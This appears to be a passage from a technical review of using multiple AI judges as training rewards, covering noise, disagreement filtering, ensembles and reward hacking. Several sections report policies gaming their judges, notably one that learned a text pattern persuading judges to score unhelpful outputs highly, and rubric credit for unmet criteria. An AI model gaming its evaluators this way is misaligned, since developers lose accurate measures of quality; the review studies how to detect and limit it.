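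Something similar seems to have happened in practice. In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with the newer DeepSeek model, the rule dropped about a quarter of 25,600 rollouts, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped ones. The rule was mostly removing answers that a lenient judge had accepted and a stricter one had not. If the judges had only favoured different answers, we would expect each to give the higher rating about half the time.

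### How solid is the gain?

RaRE scores 0.364, which is 2.5 points above the best single judge, and its 95% interval, 0.353 to 0.374, lies entirely above the single judges' intervals. But these intervals come from resampling the HealthBench prompts, so they measure only how much one trained policy's score might change with different questions. They don't account for variation between training runs with the same settings.

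The tests of different thresholds suggest that this second kind of variation is large. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tuned the threshold for the first pair on 1,000 HealthBench prompts and for the second pair on half of the benchmark.

| Threshold | Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.314 | 0.331 |
| 0.15 | 0.251 | not tested |
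| 0.25 | 0.301 | 0.235 |
| 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.365 |
| 0.35 | 0.273 | 0.337 |

Dropping 5% of the outputs helped the first pair by 1.6 points, but dropping 2% hurt it by 4.1, and it is hard to see why. This pair gave whole-number ratings on a ten-point scale, so its disagreement can't fall between 2/9 (0.22) and 3/9 (0.33). By the paper's formula, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 therefore drop exactly the same outputs. Unless the code differs from the formula, these were two runs of the same method, and their results differed by 2.9 points, more than RaRE's lead over the best single judge.

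Answer length may explain some of the jumps in the first column. The test on 1,000 prompts cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which penalises policies that write long answers. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208 on this test, compared with 0.322 on the full test, which had a much higher limit.

For the second pair, the policy with the chosen threshold scored 0.362 on the half of HealthBench that wasn't used to choose the threshold. This is good evidence that this particular policy is better, but it doesn't show that the method would produce another as good, especially since choosing the best of several training runs favours runs that got lucky.

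A comparison of weighting schemes gives similar evidence. When the researchers used each judge's highest single probability as its confidence, instead of $1/(1+V_j)$, the score on the 1,000 prompts fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. This 12-point fall looks more like an unstable training run than support for their conclusion that the shape of the whole distribution matters, because the two schemes usually give similar rewards. For essay D, the alternative weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and the weighted average is 3.71 either way. After the outputs with large disagreements are removed, the choice of weights can rarely change the reward much.

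The other comparisons give conflicting evidence about which part of the method matters. Dropping disagreements added 4.0 points for the first pair and 3.4 for the second. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped decide what to drop, the gain over GPT-4o-mini by itself was 0.3 points. With dropping still in place, using the plain mean of the two judges' scores as the reward gave a result 4.7 points lower than using GPT-4o-mini's score alone. Averaging these judges' whole-number ratings may do real harm, or one of the runs may have gone badly.

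GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the examiner, so the policies might just have learned to write answers that it scores highly. The researchers checked this by having GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regrade the same answers. RaRE still came first, with 0.355 against 0.332 for DeepSeek, the best single judge under the new examiner. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 0.339 to 0.308. The plain mean with dropping fell to 0.322, below DeepSeek alone, so only RaRE kept its lead under the new examiner.

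The gain almost disappears on the science questions, where there were five training runs per setting. The test was half of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions with an answer key. RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference of less than one question in 99, which the paper reports is not statistically significant. The plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.363, slightly better than either judge alone (0.360 and 0.345), so plain averaging may not always be a poor choice.

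On 132 HealthBench prompts about medical emergencies, all five policies trained on a single judge's scores did worse than the untrained model. So did both policies trained on panels that dropped disagreements. This may be because the judges shared a mistake.

The paper doesn't report the variance of the rewards for one judge or for two. Even if the gain is real, it could have come from less noise, from finer scores than whole numbers allow, or from the second judge's stricter standards. The paper also doesn't include a run in which the same judge scored every output twice, which would have separated the benefit of using a different judge from the benefit of having a second score.

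### Training only where judges agree

Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, took the idea of dropping disagreements further by building a training set only from pairs of responses on which the judges agreed. They had GPT-4o write two responses to each of about 10,000 open-ended prompts, so that both would be good and the difference between them subtle. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, then each chose the better response. They agreed on 63% of the pairs, whereas Yin and Shi found 80% to 90% agreement among reward models on older datasets, where the responses differed more in quality.

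The policy, Gemma-2-2B-it, was trained with SimPO instead of GRPO. SimPO works from a fixed set of response pairs and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. The scores below are percentage win rates against an older GPT-4 model on two sets of chatbot prompts, as judged by an AI model.

| Labels | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
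| None (before training) | 0 | 37.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 10,000 | 43.0 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| ArmoRM | 6,000 | 49.8 | 54.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork | 6,000 | 47.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| Both judges agree | 6,000 | 52.2 | 59.5 | 55.9 |
| ArmoRM | 10,000 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 54.7 |
| Skywork | 10,000 | 48.2 | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Both agree, random labels on the rest | 10,000 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 54.6 |

With the same number of pairs, labels that both judges agreed on beat either judge's own labels by almost four points. Training on GPT-4o's responses with random labels raised the average by 3.8 points, so random labels are a useful baseline. Compared with that baseline, the agreed labels gained 9.5 points and the single judges' labels about 5.7.

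Agreement between judges should help because a label is more likely to be right when two judges agree on it. In a simple model, two judges err independently and each is right with probability $p$, so they agree on a share $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of pairs. If that share is 0.63, $p$ is about 0.76, and the labels on which they agree are right 91% of the time. Both figures are lower if the judges share errors. When the judges disagree, one is right and the other wrong, so each judge's label is right only half the time.

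The results partly fit this. Replacing ArmoRM's labels on the disputed pairs with random ones made almost no difference (54.6 against 54.7). Replacing Skywork's lowered the score by 1.8 points, so its labels on those pairs were better than random.

Requiring both judges to agree is useful if the limit is on how many pairs the policy can train on, but not if it is on how many verdicts can be collected. Both judges had to assess all 10,000 pairs, giving 20,000 verdicts, to find the 6,000 on which they agreed. Training on all 10,000 pairs with Skywork's verdicts alone took half as many verdicts and gave slightly better results on average.

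Requiring more judges to agree lowered the AlpacaEval score. It fell to 50.8 with three judges, which left 4,000 pairs, and to 46.7 with four, which left 3,000. This is probably because there was less training data, since Skywork's labels alone gave only 39.9 with 2,000 pairs. The third judge also agreed with just 63% of the verdicts that the first two shared, not much better than chance, so requiring its agreement may have removed many good labels.

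The size of the advantage is uncertain. Yin and Shi give no repeat runs or intervals for these scores. A second AI examiner, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the policy trained on all of Skywork's labels a higher AlpacaEval score (52.8) than the one trained on agreed labels (51.4). The fairest comparison would be with the single-judge policies trained on 6,000 pairs, but they don't report this examiner's scores for those policies.

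### Removing contradictions

Judges that compare outputs in pairs can contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, asked GPT-4o to compare ten answers to each question in pairs and found at least one such cycle for 64% of programming questions and 38% of maths questions.

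Their method, Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising, treats each preference as an arrow from the better answer to the worse one. It adds up the arrows from all the judges, then eliminates every cycle by removing arrows with the smallest possible total number of votes. Finding the exact solution is too slow for large sets of answers, so the method approximates it. It then ranks each answer by how many others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows.

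Suppose five judges compare three essays. They prefer C to A by 5–0, A to F by 4–1, and F to C by 3–2, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranking the essays C, A, F contradicts four votes: the one for F over A and the three for F over C. The next best order, F, C, A, contradicts six votes, and the other four contradict between seven and eleven. The method therefore picks C, A, F, overruling the narrow majority for F over C.

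Hu and Zhang's team used three small judges (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) to choose among ten answers to each question on five benchmarks. The full method, which combines the judges' preferences and removes cycles, averaged 57.0%, compared with 54.9% when cycles were left in. An ordinary majority vote averaged 53.7%, and the best of the three small judges, with its own cycles removed, averaged 53.6%. But four of the five benchmarks have checkable answers. On the fifth, the open-ended AlpacaEval, the panel scored 32.95%, almost the same as the 32.91% for a single larger judge with a standard statistical ranking method.

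They also trained Llama-2-7B on the chosen answers. Another model wrote eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Llama-2-7B learned to imitate the answer each method picked. The table gives win rates in percent against the untrained model.

| How the training answer was chosen | AlpacaEval | LIMA | Koala | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.1 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 44.6 |
| Longest answer | 50.0 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 50.6 |
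| One large judge, contradictions resolved | 51.1 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 50.8 |
| Three small judges, cycles removed | 53.5 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 52.5 |

The panel did best on all four test sets, beating the large judge by about two points on average. But choosing the longest answer did about as well as the large judge, so some of these gains may reflect a preference for longer answers. There is no policy trained on one small judge's choices or on a plain majority vote, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from having three judges.

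Hu and colleagues prove that with enough judges the method recovers every true preference with a probability close to 1, provided that each judge gets a comparison wrong less than half the time and the judges err independently. Kohli's results suggest that real judges' errors are not independent. Removing contradictions also doesn't correct a consistent bias, because a panel that always prefers the longer essay produces no contradictions.

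### Learning how to combine the scores

A developer with some human ratings could train a small model to turn several judges' scores into one. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues tried this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), using ten judges that each scored one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. The ratings they trained it to predict came from an AI model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. One character, chosen at random, rated each of 2,000 answers.

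The measure of success was $R^2$, the share of the variance in the ratings that a method explains. The best single judge reached 0.353, the mean of all ten reached 0.498, and a small neural network reached 0.578. Averaging helped here, probably because the judges measured different things, whereas general-purpose judges on a panel mostly give the same judgement.

The network's advantage over the mean is smaller for GRPO than it looks. Stretching and shifting the judges' scores with a straight-line fit to the ratings already reached 0.544. GRPO cancels any such change when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread, so only the remaining 0.034 could matter in training. Sprejer and colleagues didn't train a policy on these scores. Also, an AI model playing a professor may share errors with AI judges that a real professor would not.

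### Asking the same judge four times

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, come closest to testing repeated calls. They trained a model to operate a computer by clicking and typing, for example to change a browser setting. A judge decided from screenshots whether the task had succeeded. The researchers called the same judge four times at temperature 1 and gave a reward only if all four verdicts were "success".

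| Judging | Precision | Recall | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Four calls, all must agree | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Precision is the share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that got a reward. For every 100 real successes, one call rewarded 62 successes and 53 failures, while four calls rewarded 51 successes and 32 failures. Voting therefore removed 40% of the false rewards and 17% of the true ones.

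If fewer than a third of the attempts really succeeded, this trade would have lowered $J$, Rad and colleagues' measure of the gap between the pass rates of good and bad outputs. The policy improved anyway, which fits their finding that passing bad outputs does more damage than failing good ones. A third version of the judge, which was also given the policy's account of what it had done, had the highest recall (74.5%) and the lowest precision (44.3%). It produced a worse policy, with a success rate of 24.0%.

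This result only weakly supports averaging essay scores. Computer tasks, unlike essays, have a definite outcome. Requiring four successes out of four also makes the judge stricter as well as more consistent, so a single call with a stricter prompt might have produced the same improvement. The 1.6-point improvement is small and comes from tests on only three applications.

### The missing experiment

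None of these experiments isolates the effect of reducing variance. *Instruction-Conditioned Motion Control for Robotic Arms* (2026) partly tests it. Its policy writes instructions, another model turns each instruction into five programs, and the reward is the average of five pass-or-fail results. Of 640 instructions, 302 had both passes and failures, so for nearly half of them the reward from a single program would have differed from the average. But the researchers changed the learning rate and the number of training passes along with the averaging, and the noise came from the programs, not from a judge.

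*Thomson* (2026) shows how to measure the noise before training. The researchers scored each output several times and compared two variances: $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$, the variance between repeated scores of the same output, and $\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$, the variance of single scores within a group. The second includes the first, so the ratio of real differences to noise is

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

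If single scores have a variance of 0.90 within a group and repeated scores of the same essay have a variance of 0.36, the ratio of signal to noise is (0.90 − 0.36) / 0.36 = 1.5. This ratio was an imperfect guide, but it helped predict which rewards would improve during training. It accounts only for noise between repeated scores, not for bias.

A clean test would train one set of policies on a single judge score per output and another on the mean of four scores from separate calls to the same judge, with everything else equal, and record the variance of the rewards in both. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of about two points, as the matching thresholds in *Judging the Judges* suggest, each set would need about 16 runs to detect a two-point gain 80% of the time. Based on that paper's figures, the 32 runs would take only about 256 hours on a single H100 chip and less than $100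 in GPT-4o-mini fees.

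## Does a panel stop a model from exploiting its judges?

A panel helps where its judges have different weaknesses, but not where they share them. Shared weaknesses matter more as training continues, because the policy moves toward whatever the judges overrate. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without a matching rise in the quality it should reflect.

### Picking the best of eight

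Random noise alone can make a chosen output look better than it is. Suppose the eight essays on driving charges all deserve exactly 5, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the eight scores will still be about $1.42\sigma$ above 5 on average. With repeat noise of 0.6 points, the winner appears to deserve nearly 5.9. If $k$ judges score each essay and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the exaggeration is

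$$1.42\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

For $k$ independent judges this is $1.42\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so using four judges instead of one reduces it from 0.85 points to 0.43. With a correlation of 0.39 between judges, four judges reduce it only to 0.63.

If the essays differ in quality, noise also leads to worse choices. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the same as the noise. The top-scoring essay then scores 1.2 points above average but is only 0.6 points better than average. With four independent judges, the top-scoring essay scores 0.96 points above average and is 0.76 points better.

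Scoring the winner again exposes this kind of error, because the new score will, on average, equal the winner's true score. The policy also can't learn to produce lucky errors, since nothing in the text predicts them. So if a fixed judge's average score on fresh outputs keeps rising, either the outputs are improving or the judge is overrating them for a repeatable reason.

### How a shared bias grows

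*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as an increase during training in the average bias of a judge's scores.

Suppose extra length improves essays on driving charges, but only up to a point. An essay with $w$ hundred extra words has a true quality of $5 + w - w^2/4$, and every judge adds one bonus point per hundred extra words.

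| Extra words | True quality | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 6 | 8 |
| 300 | 5.75 | 8.75 |
| 400 | 5 | 9 |

Training on the judges' score improves the essays for the first 200 extra words. After that, the score keeps rising while quality falls, and at 400 extra words the essays are no better than at the start. A hundred judges with the same bonus would give the same result. But if only one judge in four gave the bonus, it would average a quarter of a point, the mean score would peak at 250 extra words, and true quality at that length would be 5.94.

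A test before training could easily miss this bias. If the policy's first essays are all about the same length, the bonus barely affects their ranking and the judges look accurate. The bias starts to matter once the policy writes essays of very different lengths.

Adding a judge also adds that judge's weaknesses. Suppose four judges each give an honest essay a 5, while an essay that exploits one judge's weakness gets a 9 from that judge and a 4 from the other three. Training on the mean would still favour the second essay, which averages 5.25, but training on the median or the minimum would not, because both are 4.

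### What reward-model ensembles achieved

Most of the direct evidence on panels and reward hacking comes from reward models trained on preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids the expense of collecting many human ratings by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It trains a smaller proxy model on the gold model's preferences, optimises a policy against the proxy, and then uses the gold model to check whether the outputs have really improved.

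At first both scores rise. Then the gold score levels off and falls while the proxy's keeps climbing, which they call over-optimisation. When the policy picks the best of $n$ outputs, the gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original policy's. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger proxies delay the fall. Larger policies gain less from the optimisation, but they over-optimise by about the same amount.

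More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The results closely followed a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with and without noise in the preferences. On such a curve, each further improvement of the same size takes many times more data than the last.

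Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several proxies would do better than one. They trained five on the same data with different random seeds. In half of the experiments they also mislabelled 25% of the training pairs, to imitate disagreement among human raters. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

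$$r = \bar{r} - \lambda\,\text{Var}(r_1, \ldots, r_5)$$

Essays A and F both have a mean score of 7, but with $\lambda = 0.5$, A's scores of 7, 9 and 5 from judges P, Q and R would give a reward of 5.7, while F's scores of 7, 6 and 8 would give 6.7.

When the policy chose the best of up to 12,500 outputs, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced over-optimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which also limited the real improvement.

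These results are encouraging, but they come from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold standard that was itself a model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and found a less complete benefit. They pretrained the same network five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

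On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. On one summarisation task, the medium-sized models averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as reinforcement learning changed the policy's outputs. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more and tended to overrate the same outputs.

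Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single model. Some faults survived in every ensemble because all the members had learned the same errors from the preference data. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and the chat assistant overused formulaic layouts. Taking the minimum score worked less well here than taking the mean or the median, although it did well for Coste and colleagues.

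*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which, as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that would result from training on the average of the members' underlying preferences. A larger ensemble prevents reward hacking if that average matches true quality, but otherwise it makes the policy approach the wrong target more reliably.

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much computing power to run as a single model. In 2024 Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the models' weights instead of their scores, which produces one network that takes no more computing power than a single member. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work covered only models with the same pretraining, which form a less diverse ensemble than models pretrained separately. Weight averaging reduces differences that arise in fine-tuning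 without the extra computing power, but it leaves the errors that come from shared pretraining or shared human labels.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Today's AI judges are far more capable than those reward models, but policies still exploit them. Liu and colleagues studied reasoning judges using the gold-model design, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of these wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while others gave only a score.

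Every policy trained with a judge that gave only a score ended up severely reward hacking. Most received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also earned rising scores from the gold judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But one such policy had stopped doing the tasks. It had learned a general pattern of text that persuades judges to give high marks to unhelpful outputs. The researchers checked 100 of its outputs by hand and found the pattern throughout. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the pattern didn't help.

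The pattern also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this small policy's outputs to a stronger model's 89.6% of the time, which placed the small policy above several models that were then leading. The policies trained from two other starting models did not do as well on this test, so the exploit doesn't always work as well on a new judge.

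This is a serious reason for caution about using a second judge as a check, although these judges were closely related. The training judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and the gold judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that imitation, the gold judge did detect the reward hacking. A judge with a different origin might also have caught the original exploit.

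A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary outputs did little to predict how a policy would exploit it. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3, yet the policies trained with them exploited them in quite different ways.

### A panel used only to check

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of judges to evaluate a model but not to reward it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with one judge deciding which rubric criteria each answer met. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the model's answers to 300 test questions.

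The main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject, weighted by importance. If the judge newly credits 20 equally important criteria and all three panel members reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
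| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise because the policy is producing more false credits or because real improvements are running out. Other evidence supports the paper's reading. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. The same policy's score on HealthBench, which uses its own physician-written rubrics, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training.

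The stronger judge wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times, but its errors were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for claims they inferred but the answer didn't make, or for discussing a related topic instead of the required one. For example, a judge might credit the driving-charges essay with "answers the best objection" because it mentions commuters' costs, even though it never answers the objection.

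The panel's preference also reversed when it judged without the rubrics. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

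The rubrics probably explain much of this. They put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on errors or unwanted content. During training, the model's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. If all three panel members had supplied the reward using these rubrics, they would probably have encouraged the same changes.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, and they note that the panel may share failures with the training judges. They didn't train a policy on the panel's scores, so the study shows that a panel can detect exploitation, but not how well it would resist it if its scores were the reward.

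### A preference that two companies' models share

Meta's researchers found a bias that a panel of leading models could easily share. They published the result on a research blog in September 2026, as Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reported, and then in a full paper, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

In one experiment, researchers removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from each of a set of high-quality computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked which section was better, the judges chose the AI-written one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. Each comparison ran in both orders, so a preference for one position doesn't explain this. When the judges used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had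 helped to design, they chose the AI-written section every time.

The early rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. Sections that summarised the whole paper therefore scored well, while those that deliberately left details for later lost points. The researchers then had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the human originals scored higher. On papers not used for the revision, AI sections scored an average of 4.2 points higher than human sections before it and 2.8 points lower after it.

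The study assumes that the published section is the better one. That is reasonable on average for carefully chosen papers, but some of the replacements may have been clearer. If the assumption holds, a policy trained on the mean of these two judges' verdicts would learn to write more like the AI sections, no matter how many times each judge voted. Because the judges agreed, their bias looked like the right answer. Good human examples made it possible to find the bias and partly correct it.

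### The case that errors on hard tasks go together

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a broader argument about such errors. They examine a plan to have AI systems do the research meant to keep later AI systems safe. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success, and "hard to supervise" if people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future system's safety is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

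Their argument has three steps:

1. If human judgement of a task is flawed in a consistent way, training on that judgement produces outputs with consistent errors.
2. Optimisation for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss.
3. AI systems share training data, methods and sometimes weights, so many separate pieces of their work can be wrong for the same reason.

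The third step has the same problem as the panel, on a larger scale. Suppose ten research papers each have a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. In the second case, a reviewer who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident.

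One objection is that human research has the same faults and still makes progress. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields, where later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but reply that a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This reply is weaker for essays or everyday advice, where a developer can usually correct a bad policy after readers complain.

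Another objection is that many fuzzy tasks aren't hard to supervise. The paper puts writing in the easier group, because people can give a reliable training signal for it. The finding about AI-written paper sections doesn't contradict this, since the judges there were models. For such tasks, Ye and Benton (2026) propose training against a proxy for expert judgement, stopping when over-optimisation begins, and updating the proxy with new expert feedback on the current outputs before training resumes. This limits how long the policy can exploit any one version of the proxy. It depends on experts who can recognise good work, and the argument is that the hardest tasks lack such experts.

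The argument is also conceptual. It gives reasons to expect correlated errors but doesn't measure how strong the correlation is, and its examples from current models, such as cheating on impossible coding tests, are often easy to catch. Kohli's finding that nine judges had about two votes' worth of independent information also suggests correlated errors, but on much simpler questions. For research ideas, where even experts may misjudge what will work, it seems unwise to treat a panel's agreement as strong evidence.

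### In the reward or held back?

A developer with several judges can train on all of them or hold some out as a check. Once a judge is part of the reward, a rise in its score no longer shows that the outputs have improved, because the model may have learned to exploit that judge. A held-out judge can still reveal this if it doesn't have the same weakness.

Checking also takes far fewer scores than rewarding. With 1,024 outputs per training step, as in the study of reasoning judges, 25 steps need at least 25,600 scores. Having three other judges score 300 outputs at the end of those steps adds 900, or about 3.5%. Noise also matters less in checking, because most of it cancels in an average over 300 outputs.

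Training on a stronger judge also helps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger training judge cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. A sensible arrangement is to use the strongest affordable judge or panel as the reward and hold back at least one capable judge that makes different errors. Choosing a judge from a different company doesn't ensure this, since Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors on Kohli's panel.

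*Rubric Dropout* (2026) follows this kind of plan, with a stronger judge from another model family scoring the policy every 20 steps. The trend in the training reward and the held-back score matters more than the gap between them at any one time, because the held-back judge may be stricter. If the training reward keeps rising while the held-back score falls, training should stop. But a developer who reruns training until the held-back score is good is selecting for that judge's errors too.

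Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the same turning point without another judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The method can show when the policy has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes good answers.

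Judging a model on criteria it was not trained on can be as useful as using a judge it was not trained against. The medical panel reversed its verdict when it judged without the rubrics. Li, Jin and colleagues trained a paper-writing policy on two rounds of rubrics and kept a third for testing, with a different model as the judge. On a scale where the human originals score 10, training raised the policy's score from 8.1 to 11.3 on the first round of rubrics, left it at 10.4 on the second, and raised it from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third. The first result alone would have suggested that the policy wrote better than the experts, but on the held-back rubrics it improved less and still scored below the human originals.

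In a blind test on their own papers, the researchers also preferred the trained policy's sections to the original policy's 16 times out of 18. The test was small and the researchers had a stake in the result, but human readers can catch things that every AI judge misses. In the study of reasoning judges, reading 100 outputs revealed an exploit that had raised the scores given by the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1.

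## Do rubrics, comparisons, more outputs or step-by-step feedback reduce noise better?

When judging an output takes about as many resources as writing one, writing another output usually improves training more than judging an existing one again. Rubrics and finer rating scales can improve each judgement with little extra effort, and comparisons help a judge separate outputs that would otherwise tie. Step-by-step feedback is most useful on long tasks, if someone can judge the steps more reliably than the result.

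### Another judgement or another essay?

Suppose writing an essay costs $c_r$ and judging it once costs $c_j$. The essays' true scores have variance $\sigma_R^2$, and each judgement adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If every essay gets $k$ judgements, a budget of $B$ pays for $B/(c_r + kc_j)$ essays. The variance of the policy gradient is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{k}\right)(c_r + kc_j)$$

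Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them don't depend on $k$. The other two are $k\sigma_R^2c_j$, which grows with $k$, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2c_r/k$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of judgements is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,c_r}{\sigma_R^2\,c_j}}$$

Extra judgements are worth collecting when the judge's noise is large compared with the real differences between essays, or when essays are harder to obtain than judgements.

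Suppose repeat noise has a variance of 0.36, close to what Yagubyan measured, and the policy has converged enough that the true scores also have a variance of 0.36. Then $k^*$ is 1 if an essay uses as much of the budget as a judgement, and 2 if it uses four times as much. The table shows the gradient's variance as a share of its variance with one judgement per essay, for the same total budget.

| Judgements per essay | Essay costs the same as a judgement | Essay costs four times as much |
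|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 113% | 90% |
| 3 | 133% | 93% |
| 4 | 156% | 100% |

Even in the case that favours two judgements, the saving is only 10%, and four judgements are no better than one.

Since $k$ has to be a whole number, a second judgement is worthwhile only when $\sigma_\varepsilon^2c_r/(\sigma_R^2c_j)$ is above 2. Early in training, when the true scores might have a variance of 4, generating an essay would have to take more than 22 times as much compute as judging it. Liu and colleagues gave their reasoning judge as many chips as their policy, which suggests that judging and generating took similar amounts of compute. If the amounts are equal, a second judgement is worthwhile only once the variance of the true scores falls below 0.18.

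The formula assumes that costs simply add up, that the developer can freely change the number of outputs, and that GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. It also leaves out a benefit of extra outputs, which is the chance that one of them is unusually good and the policy learns something new from it.

Its most important assumption is that the judgements' errors are independent. If they have a correlation of $\rho$, the shared part behaves like extra variance between essays, which only more essays can dilute:

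$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,c_r}{(\sigma_R^2 + \rho\sigma_\varepsilon^2)\,c_j}}$$

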